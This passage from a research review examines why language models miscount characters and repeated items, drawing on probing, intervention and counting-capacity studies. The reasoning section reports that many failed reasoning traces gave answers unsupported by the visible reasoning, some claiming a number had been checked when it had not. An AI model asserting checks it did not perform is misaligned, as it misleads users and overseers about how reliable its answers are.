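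An experiment to separate the explanations could train a character-level model on strings of many lengths up to 50, with randomly shifted position numbers, so that neither untrained position vectors nor a single fixed length could cause the failure. The researchers would then freeze the model's weights and adjust only one scale factor on each attention head's scores and one on the read-out, using strings of 50 to 400 characters. In the space-counting layer, raising the attention scores by about half and multiplying the read-out by 64 would restore correct counts up to 400.

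If a few such factors restored accuracy, the model had the right method but its weights were too small. If accuracy returned only after retraining the whole network, a shortcut would be more likely. The same factors would have to work at every length, because at length 400, multiplying the answers by eight can also correct a model that uses a constant-factor shortcut.

Some of Chang and Bisk's results bear on this comparison, though neither they nor Yehudai and colleagues made it. Chang and Bisk's one-layer transformer with a boundary token and no position information scored 99.5 percent on selective counting in strings up to twice as long as those in training. So for counts of up to ten, the weights it had learned at length 50 were large enough at length 100. On runs of a's, however, accuracy fell to 0 percent above 50, even for models that had been perfect until then. That abrupt drop looks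 more like a missing rule for new counts than a gradual loss of precision.

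## When the count is present inside the model but the answer is wrong

Several studies from 2026 found models that gave a wrong count while their internal vectors still contained the right one. These findings challenge the explanations so far, which concern how a network forms a count and how much of it survives until the read-out: softmax turns counts into proportions, rounding merges neighboring values, and Barbero and colleagues argue that long inputs lose information on the way to the final vector.

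### Ten apples and the answer 8

Venkatesh asked five small chat models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Each word was one token, so tokenization didn't obscure the words being counted. Three models answered incorrectly, two with 8 and one with 14. Each model gave the same answer in all ten runs because it always output its most probable token.

| Model | Answer, spaces between words | Answer, commas | Probe R² | Depth at which the wrong answer settles |
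|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 | 0.997 | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 10 | 0.95 | 92.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 10 | 0.977 | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10 | 10 | 0.86 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 10 | 0.84 | – |

The R² values come from linear probes. For each layer, Venkatesh took the vector at the last token of the prompt and fitted a weighted sum of its coordinates to predict the number of apples. R² is the share of variation in the true counts that these predictions account for. The table gives R² at the layer where the wrong answer settles, or at the last layer for the two models that answered correctly.

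In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe's R² was above 0.99 from the first layer on. The lists had 3 to 15 items, so an R² of 0.99 means a typical error of about 0.4 items, and rounding usually gives the right count. In the middle layers, the probe was more accurate for repeated words than for lists of different words, although the model counted ten different words correctly.

Venkatesh used the logit lens to find where the wrong answer came from. This method applies the final normalization and output matrix to the vector from an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there, to show which number would score highest. In Llama 3.2 1B, that number was 12 at the input to layer 14 of 16, and the layer's MLP changed it to 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, it became 14 at layer 22 of 28, changed to 10 at layer 24, and returned to 14 after the MLP in layer 26. Venkatesh concludes that a late MLP overwrites a correct count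 with a fixed wrong answer.

### Switching off the MLP

The word "overwrites" doesn't describe Llama 3.2 1B well. Before layer 14, the logit lens gave 12 for every list length tested from 7 to 15, so the MLP replaced one wrong number with another. Only the probe could recover the right count.

Setting that MLP's output to zero didn't correct the answers either. The model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 apples, and it now answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15. For eight apples, its answer changed from the correct 8 to 7.

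The evidence is better in Llama 3.2 3B. When Venkatesh replaced the output of the MLP in layer 26 with its average output on lists of different words, the model gave the right count for 8, 9 and 11 apples and was off by one for 10, 12 and 15. This MLP seems to cause much of the error in the larger model, but other parts of the network must also contribute in the smaller one.

The fixed answers depended heavily on the wording and the items. Llama 3.2 3B answered 10 for two of five phrasings of the question. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X", but 10 for ten 1s or ten 0s, and 9 for ten 7s. Because the 1B model answered correctly for ten 1s and ten 0s, a learned response tied to lists of words or letters is a more plausible cause than a general limit at ten items.

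### Attention and the length of the list

Venkatesh also used entropy to test whether attention had concentrated on a few of the apples. For ten items, entropy is highest, at 2.30, when all of them get equal attention. Averaged over all layers, entropy was 2.04 to 2.17 for ten apples and 2.01 to 2.13 when a banana replaced one of them, so attention was spread fairly evenly in both cases.

This rules out one simple kind of attention failure, but not others. All five models gave wrong answers for the list with the banana too, so the comparison is between two conditions in which models failed. The calculation also left out the boundary token, which received more attention than any other token in every layer. In constructions that count with a boundary token, the count depends on how attention divides between that token and the items, which this calculation cannot detect.

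The results also don't contradict the theorems about convergence on long runs, because the probes covered only 3 to 15 items. On lists longer than about 30 items, the fixed answers drifted upward, and Llama 3.2 3B gave numbers above 40 for lists of 35 to 40 items.

### A readable count and a count in use

A successful probe shows that a vector contains information about the count, but the model may not use it. In the table, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B answered correctly even though they had the lowest last-layer R², at 0.86 and 0.84, which means a typical error of about 1.4 items. The output matrix must have used information that the probe missed.

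*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It reports that in later layers, probes predicting a single number became unreliable, while linear probes with a separate output for each count still worked.

Another difficulty is that the probe may measure the prompt's length instead of the count. In a list of identical words, each extra word makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could succeed by reading the position of the last token. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, addressed this with mixed sequences, in which the number of target items and the total length vary separately. They could read both quantities along nearly perpendicular directions in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so these models represent the count as well as the length.

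They then tested whether the models use this count to answer. Changing the readable count in the vector at the last token almost never changed the answer. Replacing the whole last-layer vector with one from another prompt made the model give that prompt's answer, so the answer depended on other parts of the vector.

Changes made earlier in the network had more effect. When Dai and Fan shifted the count at every item position from the middle layers onward, three models' answers moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift. The other three models' answers did not move. In another test, they replaced the vectors of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a different list, then let the list continue. One model gave exactly the count expected from the other list in 10 of 13 cases, another in 9 of 20 and a third in 7 of 18. Some models thus use a count stored across the items, and the count that a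 probe finds at the last token may be a by-product.

The experiments also show that the idea of a present but unused count stops working on long runs. Beyond the length at which each model could no longer count reliably, the probe reading in the earliest layers tested still rose with the true count, but more slowly. In the last layer it fell as the count rose, and the probe did not recover the exact number in any layer tested. The network has therefore lost at least the exact count in a form these probes can read.

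### Odd lengths and even answers

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) investigated whether different models fail in the same way. They asked seven chat models to count the items in the same 1,300 lists, each 3 to 15 items long. Most lists contained different words, so this task is closer to measuring length than to counting copies of one symbol.

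Qwen 2.5 32B counted lists of common words correctly 100 percent of the time at length 10, 5 percent at 11, 75 percent at 12, 25 percent at 13, 85 percent at 14 and 0 percent at 15. It tended to answer 12 for lists of 11 and 14 for lists of 15.

In the table below, the odd-even gap is the accuracy at lengths 10, 12 and 14 minus the accuracy at lengths 11, 13 and 15, in percentage points, across all kinds of list. The other columns are percentages for 520 lists of common words. For the lists the model got wrong, the last two columns show how often probes recovered the true count and how often they recovered the model's answer.

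| Model | Odd-even gap | Correct answers | True count recovered | Stated number recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +40 | 70 | 85 | 45 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | +39 | 40 | 93 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +36 | 58 | 89 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24 | 39 | 90 | 67 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +10 | 89 | 86 | 44 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +5 | 30 | 95 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 | 47 | 96 | 76 |

OLMo had no reliable gap and favored a few middle-sized numbers, while Llama nearly always answered too low. Even models from the same family could differ. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 tended to give the same number for longer lists, so it did better on odd lengths than on even ones. If attention or the number of items alone explained the errors, we would expect them to be more similar across models.

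Tokenization doesn't explain the errors well either. Random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as common words, yet all seven models counted them 7 to 24 points more accurately. Ait Hou and colleagues caution that random strings are also easier to tell apart.

The probes recovered the true count in 85 to 96 percent of the cases with a wrong answer. When the researchers shuffled the counts in the training data, probe accuracy fell to about 7 percent, so the probes weren't succeeding by chance. But a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 9.9 for every list of 11 to 15 items and was never right. The probe could read the count for lengths within its training range, but the count did not continue along the same line to higher numbers.

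Qwen writes 12 as two tokens, and the vector in question produces only the first, which may explain the low recovery of stated numbers in Qwen. When a list had 11 items and the first 1 was already written, Qwen 2.5 32B gave a second digit of 2 a probability of 88.5 percent and the correct 1 only 11.1 percent. Character-level models also write their answers digit by digit, so they too could get the first digit right and the last one wrong.

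### How much a late repair achieves

If a late MLP simply overwrites the count, weakening or reversing its output should restore the correct answer. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this by multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5 on failures at lengths 11, 13 and 15. They used half of the failures to choose the best layer and the other half to measure success. The change repaired 20 percent of failures in Qwen 2.5 32B, 25 percent in Qwen 2.5 14B and 5.5 percent in Gemma 2 27B. An early trial on eight failures of Qwen 2.5 32B had repaired six, but those few selected examples were misleading.

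In Qwen 2.5 32B, the repair corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. When the researchers varied the strength of one late MLP, accuracy on odd lengths rose from 58.1 to 65.3 percent as accuracy on even lengths fell from 86.5 to 75.5 percent. The MLP seems to shift the balance between neighboring answers, so removing its effect replaces one kind of error with another.

The preference for even numbers existed before instruction tuning. On common words, the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B had an odd-even gap of 47 points, and instruction tuning widened it to 77. The researchers also searched the public training text of OLMo but found nothing that explained the numbers it gave most often. The odd-even gap nearly vanished in Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B when they had to list the items before answering.

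### Letter counts and the output matrix

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* found a similar gap for letters in single words, with true counts of 1 to 3. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, linear probes at the word's last token recovered the letter count more than 80 percent of the time in most layers. In Qwen 2.5 3B, probe accuracy stayed below 80 percent at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some information had been lost before then. The last layers then raised the probability of 1, the model's habitual answer. The failure therefore arises partly in moving the count to the end of the prompt and partly in the final layers.

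*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) attributes the error to the output matrix, which has one row of weights for each token. A token's score is the product of its row and the final vector, so a count stored at right angles to the digit rows has no direct effect on the digits' scores. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine between the direction of the count and the rows for number tokens averaged 0.016, where 0 means a right angle. This is about the same as for random directions.

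Later layers can still turn the count toward the digit rows, so a right angle between them in an early layer is not in itself a fault. But the logit lens would miss a count stored at a right angle to those rows, which may be why it gave 12 in Llama 3.2 1B where the probe found the right number.

Garcia then retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9. When the model could choose only among those digits, accuracy rose from 49.3 to 98.0 percent on a letter-counting task and from 13.7 to 60.7 percent on counting animals in a passage. The final vector must therefore contain much of the information needed to choose the digit. But when the model could output any token, it answered none of the animal questions correctly even with the retrained rows, because spaces, line breaks and other tokens scored higher than the digits. Retraining part of the attention layers raised accuracy to 83.1 percent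 on a mix of tasks, though this may have taught the model to count better instead of exposing a count it already had.

A character-level model would have less of this problem because its digits compete with at most a few hundred other tokens, compared with about 152,000 in Qwen3-8B.

*RepProbe* (2026) found a gap between the accuracy of a linear probe and that of the model's own answers in a model that counts repeated actions in videos. The paper argues that the probe has no more capacity than the output matrix, which is also linear and works on the same vector. That is true of what an output matrix could compute after retraining, but the existing matrix has to serve every kind of text the model writes, so its rows may be poorly suited to counting.

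### Measurements for a character-level model

All of these results come from subword models or models that process images and video. To find out whether a character-level model fails in the same way, researchers would first need one that often miscounts. They could then give it strings of equal length with different numbers of r's in random places, so that neither the length nor the position of the last character reveals the count.

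The probes should have a separate output for each count and read the vector at each position where the model writes a digit. Their accuracy matters most on examples the model gets wrong. If a probe recovers the correct count of 12 when the model answers 13, the count is present in the network and the error arose at a later step. If the probe also tends to give 13, the error probably arose earlier, for example in attention. Repeating this with 5, 15, 50 and 150 r's would show whether the cause changes as the count grows.

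To test whether the model uses the readable count, the researchers could take one string with 7 r's and another with 9, and copy the vectors at the letter positions from one into the other. If the later layers depend on these vectors, the answer should change to match the string they came from. The researchers could also replace each late MLP's output with its average over correctly answered strings, and report how many wrong answers this corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong.

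The training data may matter as much as the architecture. A preference for 8 or 12 could come from ordinary text, where some numbers are more common than others, and a character-level language model would be trained on the same text. Training one network on ordinary text plus counting questions, and an identical one on counting questions alone, would show whether such preferences appear only in the first. In a hierarchical byte-level model, the same probes should also be applied to the vectors just before and after the bytes merge into patches, since the count could be lost there, before any late layer could override it.

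## Counting step by step, and how far current models get

Writing out the steps lets a transformer keep a running tally, which its fixed stack of layers doesn't provide. But the model must then track its position in the string from one step to the next.

### A written tally

To count the r's in "strawberry", a character-level model could write each letter followed by the number of r's so far:

s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3

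At each step, the network only has to find the next letter of the word and add 1 to the last number it wrote if that letter is an r. The written tally also keeps high counts from crowding together, because the digits that distinguish 80 from 81 have separate embeddings.

Finding the next letter is the riskier operation. One way to do it is to search the word for the letters it has just written. The last letter alone isn't enough, since "strawberry" has three r's, but the last two letters are: an a follows "tr", an r follows "er" and a y follows "rr". The table shows what happens if this search goes wrong:

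| Error | What the model writes after "b 1" | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| None | e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3 | 3 |
| Skips an r | e 1, r 2, y 2 | 2 |
| Copies an r twice | e 1, r 2, r 3, r 4, y 4 | 4 |
| Returns to the first r | e 1, r 2, a 2, w 2, b 2, e 2, r 3, r 4, y 4 | 4 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the totals are wrong because the model added up the wrong letters, and later steps build on the error.

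If each step fails independently with probability $\gamma$, a count over $N$ steps is free of errors with probability

$$(1-\gamma)^N.$$

With an error rate of 1 percent per letter, the chance of making no errors is 90 percent for 10 letters, 37 percent for 100 and 5 percent for 300. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* as a rough explanation of why written reasoning still fails on long inputs.

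Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, also blame accumulating errors, among other causes. They asked models how often one character occurs in a paragraph from Wikipedia. OpenAI's o1 solved every problem. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which also reason before they answer, solved at most 15 percent, even with five attempts at each problem. All three models are now old, but the gap between them shows that reasoning in writing doesn't guarantee an accurate count.

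Yehudai and colleagues likewise report that Gemma 2 became less accurate as length increased, even when it reasoned step by step. In the 2026 version of their paper, however, they attribute the decline of pretrained models to larger vocabularies, independent of length. Vocabulary growth would matter little for a character-level model.

### What reasoning adds to a direct answer

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) showed seven models letters one at a time, each in a separate conversation turn, so no tokenizer could merge neighboring letters. After the last letter, the models had to say which of two target letters had occurred more often. The basic version had 40 letters, split about 22 to 18. Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning, given the same preceding conversation both times.

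On average, direct answers were about as good as an uninformed guess, and they were worse in all conditions except the two with the largest relative difference between the letters. Xue and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly a letter at each position shifted the answer. In direct answers, the last few letters had far more weight than those in the middle, an imbalance like the one over-squashing could cause.

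After the models reasoned, the weights were nearly equal, but attention at the final step still favored the first and last letters of the input. In the reasoning texts examined closely, the models went through the letters again, wrote down intermediate counts and used them to answer. Reasoning therefore seems to have produced a new count rather than improved access to an existing one. However, Xue and colleagues examined only a few such texts closely, and comparing two letters is easier than stating an exact total.

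In every model, each new count required reasoning that grew longer with the number of letters. Practice did not remove the need for this reasoning. When the models played ten games in one conversation and learned after each whether they had been right, their direct answers became less accurate and more confident.

Shan and colleagues tested counting in longer inputs by scattering 1 to 20 short records, each giving a city's score, through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asking models how many records there were. When models answered directly on 1,000-token passages, median accuracy across 12 groups of models was 100 percent for 3 records, 30 percent for 10 and 0 percent for 20. Reasoning raised average accuracy over all lengths and counts by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group.

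The improvement was much smaller in some long passages. With five records in 1,000 tokens, reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, from 37 to 100 percent. With five records in 20,000 tokens, it raised accuracy only from 33 to 43 percent. Both cases required the same number of additions, so the longer passage must have made the records harder to find or keep track of.

Shan and colleagues compared attention in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B during direct answers and during reasoning. For a direct answer, the heads most involved in finding records covered about 80 percent of them at once. During reasoning, heads focused on one record at a time and moved to the next as the model's written list grew. They also tested whether a simple classifier could tell from an internal vector how many records the model had passed. In Qwen3-8B, the classifier was right 46 percent of the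 time for vectors at the records in the passage and 98 percent of the time for vectors at the items in the written list.

Those two figures overstate how much the internal count improved. The comparison used only lists that the model had numbered consecutively, so each item's number was already in the text. Another experiment with unnumbered lists showed a similar pattern of finding items and updating a count, which suggests that the written digits are not the whole explanation.

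### The longest run that current models can count

The records in that task differ from one another, and so do most neighboring letters in a word. Dai and Fan measured how far models can count when all items are identical. They asked each model to count the a's in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a", starting with a single a and adding one each time. They told the models to answer with only a whole number, though reasoning models could reason first, and switched off tools such as code.

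They define counting capacity as the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. For every possible boundary $\tau$, let $n_1$ be the number of tested lengths up to $\tau$ and $c_1$ the number of exact answers among them, and let $n_2$ and $c_2$ be the same for longer sequences. With $p_1 = c_1/n_1$ and $p_2 = c_2/n_2$, the capacity is the boundary that maximizes

$$c_1\ln p_1 + (n_1-c_1)\ln(1-p_1) + c_2\ln p_2 + (n_2-c_2)\ln(1-p_2),$$

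provided that $p_1 > 1/2 > p_2$ and that two rates fit the answers clearly better than one. This is better than taking the first wrong answer, because in 284 of 296 measurements the model was right again at some greater length.

The study covers 205 models released from 2023 to 2026, many of them measured both with and without reasoning. Where wrong answers marked the limit, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. The median was 27 for models from 2024 and 56 for models from 2026, which can take in far longer texts. Newer models did not always count further than their predecessors. The table shows some of the models that Dai and Fan measured in both settings, where "≥" means that the model used up its output limit before wrong answers fixed the boundary:

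| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | ≥72 |

A repeated measurement of the same model can differ by 20 to 30 percent, so small differences in the table mean little.

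Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the catalogue lists without a reasoning label, had a capacity of 317. It was right at nearly every length up to that point. In repeated tests, its accuracy was still at least 80 percent at 313 items but had dropped to 20 percent or less by 345. For the models tested repeatedly, this drop typically spanned about a tenth of a model's capacity.

Independent errors cannot produce such a sudden failure. If every item carried the same small risk of error $\gamma$, accuracy over $N$ items would be $(1-\gamma)^N$. With 80 percent accuracy at 313 items, it would not fall to 20 percent until about 2,260 items. Something that affects the whole count must change near the boundary.

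The wrong answers also follow patterns. Beyond the boundary, models often gave the same round number for sequences of different lengths, or missed the true count by a round amount such as 50 or 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a capacity of 352, was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors beyond its boundary. It made the same error in 31 of 62 cases when asked to write the number in words, so the error doesn't come from writing digits.

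When Gemini had to give only the last digit of the count, it was right in 233 of 240 tests on sequences of up to 479 items. It could therefore tell odd from even at lengths where it usually got the total wrong. This may be because it counts in blocks while reasoning and loses some of them. Losing ten blocks of ten would change the total by 100 without changing the last digit.

Capacity also depends on the symbols. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 a's when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). The same change reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's capacity from 370 to 42 and left Gemini 3.7 Flash's almost unchanged, at 351 and 349. If a model used a procedure that counted items regardless of their form, changing the separator would not have this effect. Still, across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, the choice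 of model explained 77 percent of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and the symbols explained only 6 percent.

A model with a capacity of 317 may still fail to count 317 r's in ordinary text. When Dai and Fan mixed the target with other items, the direct answers of six open models were right only 10 to 48 percent of the time, at counts the same models handled well in uniform sequences. All these results are for chat models that read subword tokens, so the numbers themselves are weak evidence about a character-level model.

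### Why reasoning loses its place in a run

Dai and Fan could confirm that reasoning had been switched off in 77 models. With reasoning on, these models typically used 224 times as many output tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero. Half of the changes were between a loss of 3 items and a gain of 7. When the researchers quadrupled the output limit for the 16 reasoning models that had exhausted it, the median change rose only to one item.

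This seems to contradict the benefits that Xue, Shan and their colleagues measured. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* even summarizes earlier work (2026) as showing that explicit reasoning, rather than scale or fine-tuning, reliably makes models count letters correctly. The difference probably lies in the input. In "strawberry", the two most recent letters show the model where to continue, but in a run of a's, every pair is "aa". After the model writes "57", nothing in the text shows which a was the fifty-seventh.

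Dai and Fan support this explanation with tasks that also need many steps but use items the model can tell apart. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 89 a's, but it applied lists of up to 320 additions and subtractions to a starting number without a sustained loss of accuracy. It also followed a chain of 299 words in which each word pointed to the next. Long calculations are therefore possible when each step has its own recognizable place in the input.

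The researchers also classified 697 reasoning texts that led to wrong answers. In 247 of them, the model counted its own text, such as a copy of the sequence or a numbered list, instead of the input. Of these, 125 stopped at a round total, which helps explain the preference for round answers. One model listed numbers up to 1,000 before it wrote that it still had to count the actual sequence.

In 434 of the 697 texts, the final answer did not follow from the visible reasoning. Some texts gave a number first, followed by a claim that it had been checked. Dai and Fan classified the texts with help from a language model, and they could see only the reasoning that providers show, which is sometimes a summary of the real reasoning.

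A character-level model would face the same problem with a run of 80 r's, even though it receives each r separately. Position information could help if the network learned to match written numbers to places in the input, so that it could use a written "57" to find the fifty-eighth r. This matching could fail on strings longer than those in training. Words with varied letters should be easier to work through.

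### Splitting a run into countable parts

Another solution is to put landmarks into the run. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, divided lists of one repeated word with vertical bars, as in "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple". The model had to count each part, write down the partial counts and add them. For comparison, the researchers also tested undivided lists and direct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for the longest lists each model received:

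| Model and list length | Undivided, direct | Undivided, with steps | Divided, direct | Divided, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 41–50 items | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B, 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, 41–50 | 4 | 5 | 75 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 | 24 | 26 | 11 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 | 20 | 60 | 79 | 91 |

For most models, written steps barely helped without the bars, which agrees with Dai and Fan's results on identical items. Two models in the table are exceptions to Hasani and colleagues' conclusion that only the combination works. Qwen 2.5 Math did better without written steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with either change alone. Gemini is a reasoning model, so it may have added partial counts before its "direct" answer.

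Most of the remaining errors came from counting the items within each part. When GPT-4o failed, its partial counts were wrong, but it always added them correctly. With parts of 15 to 25 items, its partial counts were correct in 89 percent of cases. Smaller parts would be easier to count but leave more numbers to add.

To see how the method works, the researchers examined Qwen 2.5 7B with a tool from *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. The tool moves the vector of one item into an empty counting prompt and records which number the model then gives. It showed that the internal count restarted after each bar, so the last item or separator in each part held the count for that part alone. Attention heads in the later layers carried this number to the written partial count. Without written steps, some wrong answers equaled the size of the largest part,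 including 44 percent of Llama 3's errors on lists of 11 to 30 items.

The researchers then tested whether the final answer depends on these partial counts. In one example, the model had written 7, 4 and 8 for one list and 5, 6 and 3 for another, with totals of 19 and 14. They swapped the internal vectors for the second part between the two lists and left the visible text unchanged. The totals changed to 21 and 12, as they would if the model added 6 instead of 4 for the first list and 4 instead of 6 for the second.

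A practical weakness of this method is that it relied on a program to insert the bars. To split a run of r's by itself, a model would have to copy the run and add a bar after every eight letters or so, which requires counting to eight correctly each time and detecting the end of the input.

### Leaving the count to a program

A model that can run code doesn't need to count. The Python expression `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3, and the same method gives an exact answer for a string of any practical length. It also gets around the tokenizer because it works on characters. Many models count short inputs correctly without tools, so Yehudai and colleagues go too far in concluding that reliable counting requires code or a similar tool. But no model in Dai and Fan's study counted reliably without tools beyond a few hundred items.

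But the program counts only the string it receives. If the model has to write that string into its code, it must copy every character correctly. Writing `"r" * 80` instead doesn't help, because that already requires the count.

Dai and Fan tested this copying step by asking two models to pass a sequence of identical items to a tool word for word. The model with a counting capacity of 352 copied correctly up to 420 items. On longer sequences, it left out blocks of items, making its copies 50 to 200 items too short. The model with a capacity of 89 copied correctly up to 448 items and then repeated material, making some copies as many as 475 items too long. Both models, especially the second, could copy longer sequences than they could count, but when a copy was wrong, a program would have counted the wrong string.

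A character-level model makes more copying decisions than a subword model for the same text, and it can skip or repeat a letter at each one. Dai and Fan point out that a system can avoid copying by giving the tool a reference to the stored input. If the user's text is already in a file or a variable called `text`, the model only has to write `text.count("r")`, and the length of the text no longer matters to the network.
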